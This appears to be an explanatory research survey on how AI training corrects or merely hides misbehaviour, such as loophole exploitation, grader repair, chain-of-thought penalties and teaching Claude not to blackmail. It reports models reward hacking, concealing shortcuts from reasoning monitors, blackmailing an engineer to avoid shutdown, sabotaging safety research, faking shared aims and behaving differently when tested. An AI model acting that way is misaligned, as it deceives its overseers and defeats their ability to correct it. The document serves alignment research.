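These totals may overstate how open-ended the process is. The later loopholes didn't score higher, as the best score never came after round 50, and for tickets and credit cards it came at the very start. Many later plans also kept an earlier mechanism and adapted the wording to the latest prohibition, so the totals include variations on the same trick. This pattern closely fits Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy.

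In the last round, no plans passed the check in four of the systems, and 17% passed in the fifth. The prohibitions had become hard to satisfy, which could mean that they blocked most of the loopholes or that they now forbade honest plans too. Unlike Zeng and colleagues' loop, SocioHack has no step that tests whether honest behaviour is still allowed.

Nobody repaired the scoring, so a plan that exploited a loophole still earned its points unless a written prohibition covered it. The ranking also lets the policy earn a good reward for the best of several poor plans, because a permitted plan that doesn't beat the record receives between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how it compares with the others in its group. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward.

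They also warn that the simulation is evidence that training can produce this behaviour, but doesn't measure damage in the real world. The simulated institutions are simpler than real ones, and the historical amendments cover only loopholes that regulators noticed. The AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 comparisons, but it sometimes gave too much credit to broad plans or missed legal subtleties. The researchers didn't test defences such as human review or formal checking of the rules.

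### Repairing the measure or prohibiting the exploit

Exploits became rarer in Zeng and colleagues' experiment but kept appearing in Liu and colleagues' SocioHack. Zeng and colleagues changed how the grader measured success, then tested the grader with models that didn't learn from their attacks. Liu and colleagues left the measurement unchanged, prohibited one loophole after another and kept training the policy. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

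Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) help separate them in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, because they repaired graders while the policy was still training. One of their programming tasks shows why the kind of repair matters. The program has to calculate a value from an input number, but the only two tests used 3 and 7, for which the correct value is 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number of the same type, including 15, for which the correct value is 5.

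A developer could prohibit programs that always return 1 for such numbers, but the policy could then use a slightly different formula that still gets 3 and 7 right but fails on other numbers. Adding a test for 15 rules out every formula that gets 15 wrong, including ones nobody has seen. On 32 tasks with very few tests, Lu and colleagues' system added tests like this during training, and cheating fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. Some wrong formulas presumably passed the new tests too.

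The main experiment used 256 tasks, with eight kinds of weakness among their graders. The policy was a small Qwen3 model that had already learned from 8,000 honest demonstrations and 3,000 cheating ones. When a detector suspected cheating, the attempt kept its reward, but a larger model began repairing the grader for later attempts. The repair took effect only if the suspected exploit failed and known honest solutions still passed. The system could also copy a successful repair to other tasks with the same weakness.

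The first column shows the share of cheating over 160 training steps, and the second shows the share of 120 unfamiliar tasks that the finished policy solved honestly at least once in eight tries.

| Response to cheating | Cheating during training | Unfamiliar tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove any task with a suspicious attempt | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give suspicious attempts zero reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
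| Repair each grader once, before training | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair once and copy repairs to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training and copy repairs | 0.06% | 46.7% |

A policy in training didn't get ahead of the repairs here, which suggests that SocioHack's endless loopholes result more from its unrepaired scoring than from continued training. Training can still make the problem worse. In SocioHack, the trained policy found 61.25% of the historical loopholes, while a model that saw the growing list of prohibitions but received no training found 42.81%.

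The table only modestly supports repairing graders repeatedly. Before training, the repair model could fix only nine tasks when it treated each separately. Copying repairs to similar tasks protected 192 of the 256, which was enough to keep cheating near zero. Repairing during training protected the remaining 64, and the policy solved more unfamiliar tasks (46.7% versus 41.7%), but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely and each method had only one training run.

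Removing suspicious tasks failed because the detector made mistakes. Each task had 16 attempts, and a false alarm on any one of them removed the task, so only five tasks were left by step 55. Reflection AI discarded hackable tasks before training and from a far larger supply, so its policy wouldn't have had this problem. It may still have lost some of the more useful tasks, since Lu and colleagues found that cheating appeared earliest on difficult tasks, where honest solutions were rare.

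Giving zero reward for suspicious attempts stopped the cheating, but it also penalized slow, correct programs. Honest solutions that lost their reward outnumbered real cheats by more than ten to one. False alarms did not cause this harm when the system repaired graders instead. A repair that blocked an honest solution mistaken for an exploit would normally block the known honest solutions too, and so fail the checks. The detector raised 448 such false alarms in two runs, and the checks rejected every resulting repair.

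Lu and colleagues also had time to make repairs, because cheating became common only around step 72 without any defence. Waiting 50 steps before activating each repair raised the average share of cheating to just 0.38%, although the policy then solved fewer unfamiliar tasks. A larger model might discover exploits sooner, and it would probably find kinds that the eight groups of tasks didn't contain. Zeng and colleagues' results with visible code suggest that many exploits would remain even in repeatedly repaired graders.

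Some measures are also much harder to repair than a set of tests. A programming task has correct answers, and each additional test can bring the grader closer to them. In SocioHack's airline system, the points reflect money saved and a successful arrival, and a traveller who exploits a loophole achieves both. A repaired score would have to reflect the purpose of the airline's rules. Regulators often can't measure that directly either, so they prohibit particular practices and revisit the rules later.

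Repairing a grader also doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. In one run, Lu and colleagues started with a policy that cheated in 88.3% of its attempts and began repairing the graders. Cheating on the training tasks fell to zero within two steps. After 80 steps, the policy still cheated in 85.7% of attempts on unfamiliar tasks whose graders had their original weaknesses.

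## Corrections that hide an error or fix only the tested case

If Lu and colleagues had tested their policy only on tasks with repaired graders, it would have appeared fixed. So when measured errors fall, the model may have stopped making them, but it may also be making them less visibly or avoiding them only in situations like those in the test. Google and Anthropic have each published an example.

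### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reveals that a model is about to cheat. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning and caught it reward hacking in programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model. Developers may be tempted to also have the monitor lower the model's score whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

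*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

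If those features fairly measure how often the model cheated, it took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly fell only from 89 to 80. The vocabulary therefore shrank much faster than the open cheating, perhaps because the model mentioned each shortcut fewer times. A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that the fault had more than halved, when it had probably grown by a quarter.

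Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop. However, the evidence comes from one small run, and the features of the solutions are only an indirect sign of cheating.

A model can avoid such a penalty by working honestly or by keeping quiet about the shortcut, and only the second option keeps the reward that the shortcut earns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model works honestly in 60% of its attempts, takes a shortcut and mentions it in 35%, and takes one silently in 5%. A flawed grader scores shortcuts 2 points above honest work. The developers then subtract 4 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. With β = 1, the formula from the chatbot example gives these shares after training:

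| Scoring | Honest | Mentioned shortcut | Silent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Shortcuts score 2 points more | 17% | 73% | 10% |
| The same, minus 4 points for mentioning one | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Honest work scores 2 points more | 92% | 7% | 1% |

The penalty halves the total number of shortcuts compared with the flawed grader alone, but the total is no lower than before training, and almost nine in ten shortcuts are now silent. Repairing the grader works much better because it removes the reward for the shortcut itself.

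Demonstration training can hide an error in the same way. If developers delete every example whose reasoning mentions cheating, the examples that cheat without mentioning it stay in the data, and the model learns to copy them. This differs from OpenAI's filtering of "goblin" because that word was itself the fault, while a mention of cheating is only evidence of one.

Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* is a little more favourable to such penalties. With light optimisation, including a monitor in the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents, but the paper warns about encouraging models to obscure their reasoning. A developer who wanted the early benefit would have to stop before concealment began, and the monitor would become less reliable just when the developer needed it to decide when to stop.

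Scoring only the final answer is safer, but may not fully protect the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments with a small Qwen3 model solving text puzzles, explains why. A model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, rewarding the answers also reinforces that reasoning, even though the judge never reads it.

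### Teaching Claude not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company tried to correct this in its Claude models. They attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In the dilemmas, the model had to act by itself with software tools, and it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

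Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4. The main test measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged across three kinds of scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation. They then tried better responses, and finally conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

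| Demonstrations | Millions of tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good actions in test-like scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning, in the same scenarios | about 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the test, removed only a third of the errors. Adding the reasons for that behaviour removed most of the rest, reducing the error rate from 15% to 3%. Both sets demonstrated the same choice, so the improvement must come from what the responses contained. To get these responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then deleted the instructions before training.

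The advice set needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest test-like set, but the change of situation only partly explains this. Claude also compared every piece of advice with the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and rewrote it to fit. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training, so advice on dilemmas did little until the answers were good enough.

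The demonstrator here was Claude Sonnet 4 itself. Given the constitution and a second attempt at each answer, it could write better examples than its ordinary behaviour would suggest, much as an assisted overseer does in amplification. People had to write the constitution but not the thousands of answers, which greatly reduces the human hours needed to correct demonstrations.

#### Results on other tests

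The researchers then ran an automated audit of the models' behaviour in a much wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve the audit results, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it lowers the score that would reveal a problem without doing much to fix the problem.

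Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. The later models had many other improvements, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

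Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's expectations of how an AI system behaves. They took a model that had only been pretrained, continued its pretraining on fictional stories about AI systems acting well and artificial documents about Claude's constitution, and then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because they cover only blackmail and the experiment started from a pretrained model.

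Stories may work because they can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. But the researchers are unsure which features matter, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

#### Demonstrations, ratings or content

All the conversations in the table are demonstrations. Training on documents and stories also teaches a model to reproduce text, though an essay about principles doesn't show how to perform a task. The study doesn't compare copying fairly with training on ratings, so it doesn't show that copying generalises better. The researchers mostly used demonstrations because they could try many versions quickly. They report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards, but they give no figures.

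When the researchers used Anthropic's existing reward model to select which responses to copy, the result was even worse than the 15% they got with a language model as the judge. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging proper behaviour in these situations. A fault shared by the judge and the policy can therefore make both the demonstrations and the reward worse.

Ratings worked better when the training situations were more varied. Anthropic's older safety training rewarded good responses to harmful requests in simple chats. Kutasov and colleagues kept the same requests but added more complicated background instructions and descriptions of software tools that were useless for these requests. Misbehaviour in the blackmail-type scenarios then fell somewhat faster than with the simple chats alone. With either training method, the successful corrections used material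 that covered more situations or explained the desired behaviour.

The benefit of the documents also survived later reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three of four versions of a smaller model on documents about the constitution, then rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The three trained on documents stayed ahead of the fourth. This was a favourable test because the rewards encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when training rewards it.

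### Misconduct that spreads from cheating

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) follows up an experiment that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. The Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real tasks. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a coding agent, it tried to sabotage safety research, including the code for the experiment.

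Anthropic's researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using ratings of the model's responses to chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar result with demonstrations in test-like scenarios, so narrow corrections are not limited to training on demonstrations.

*Inoculation prompting* worked most reliably. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer leads to wider misconduct, presumably because the model doesn't learn to treat its cheating as rule-breaking. The correction takes only a few lines of text, but it doesn't fix the cheating itself, and developers must control the prompts throughout training.

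Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn the same message beforehand, from documents. They generated about 56,000 documents, totaling 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these together with ordinary text, then gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass.

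The documents succeeded on every measure of belief in the study. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view under challenge, and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. On a score averaging ten measures of misconduct, the runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompts kept the score close to that of models that hadn't learned to cheat.

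A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion would have expected the opposite result. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with other misconduct, and that the documents couldn't override the link. The documents may even have strengthened it. In a separate test, documents linked reward hacking with a particular style of ethical reasoning, and the model used that style much more often after learning to cheat. So documents could add a link that the model didn't already have.

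This doesn't refute the results with Claude's constitution. Jose and Stastny's documents excused bad behaviour, whereas Anthropic's described good behaviour. They also used one model, one set of tasks and much less text than a company might use for its constitution. An OpenAI study they cite is a more direct challenge. It found that training on documents about well-behaved AI improved results in settings similar to the documents, but the benefit often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training.

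Inoculation prompting isn't a settled remedy either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with openly available tools. According to Jose and Stastny, it found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models tested.

### How widely corrections carry over

Anthropic still considered the problem unsolved seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than an experimental result, but it comes from a team that investigates misbehaviour in the company's models.

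The best evidence on the other side comes from the same company. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. Each agent searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and used the results to improve its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten faults, largely without making the models less capable. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

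Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. If the agents keep that advantage on new faults, people could need far fewer hours to find a correction, whichever training method it uses.

These results are compatible with Lindsey's. Chen and colleagues studied faults that already had public benchmarks, whereas goblins had none when they first appeared. The agents also had to improve on several benchmarks at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations alone, and a method that exploits the quirks of one is less likely to do well on all three. Finally, Chen and colleagues report the strongest methods found, while Lindsey describes what often happens.

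### What a test of a correction needs

A useful test has to include situations that differ from the training material in more than wording. For Claude, that meant moving from chats to tasks that use tools. The test also has to be large. If a model still makes the error in 1% of new situations, developers need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Developers need some audits that play no part in the correction. They often choose the version of the training data that scores best on a test. When they do this many times, the test gradually becomes part of the training, even if the model never sees its questions. ChatGPT's flattering update did well in a user trial that relied on the same kind of approval as its new reward. Anthropic's audit was informative about the artificial dilemmas because the researchers hadn't built the dilemmas to improve results on that audit.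 Developers also need to repeat such audits after later training, since the documents about reward hacking looked effective until reinforcement learning began.

Even an unused audit can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. OpenAI notes on its alignment research blog that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests. A model might behave well in every audit but less well in ordinary use. Comparing its behaviour in realistic cases that it identifies as tests with its behaviour in realistic cases that it doesn't would give some idea of the difference.

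To find concealed errors, developers need evidence other than the model's own account of its work. In programming, they can examine the solution, as Google did, or run it on inputs the model hasn't seen. They can then check how many of the confirmed errors the model had mentioned. If the model mentions fewer errors but the number of confirmed errors doesn't fall, the correction has only hidden the problem.

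Such corrections are harder to detect when nobody can check the work independently, as with advice or a research plan, and written reasoning may become less useful in those cases. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that no benchmark for this ability existed when Google released the model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

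Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Such a monitor could catch an error that the model never mentions. It would be most useful as a test if developers kept it out of the reward, because a model trained against the monitor might learn to evade it, much as Google's model learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.
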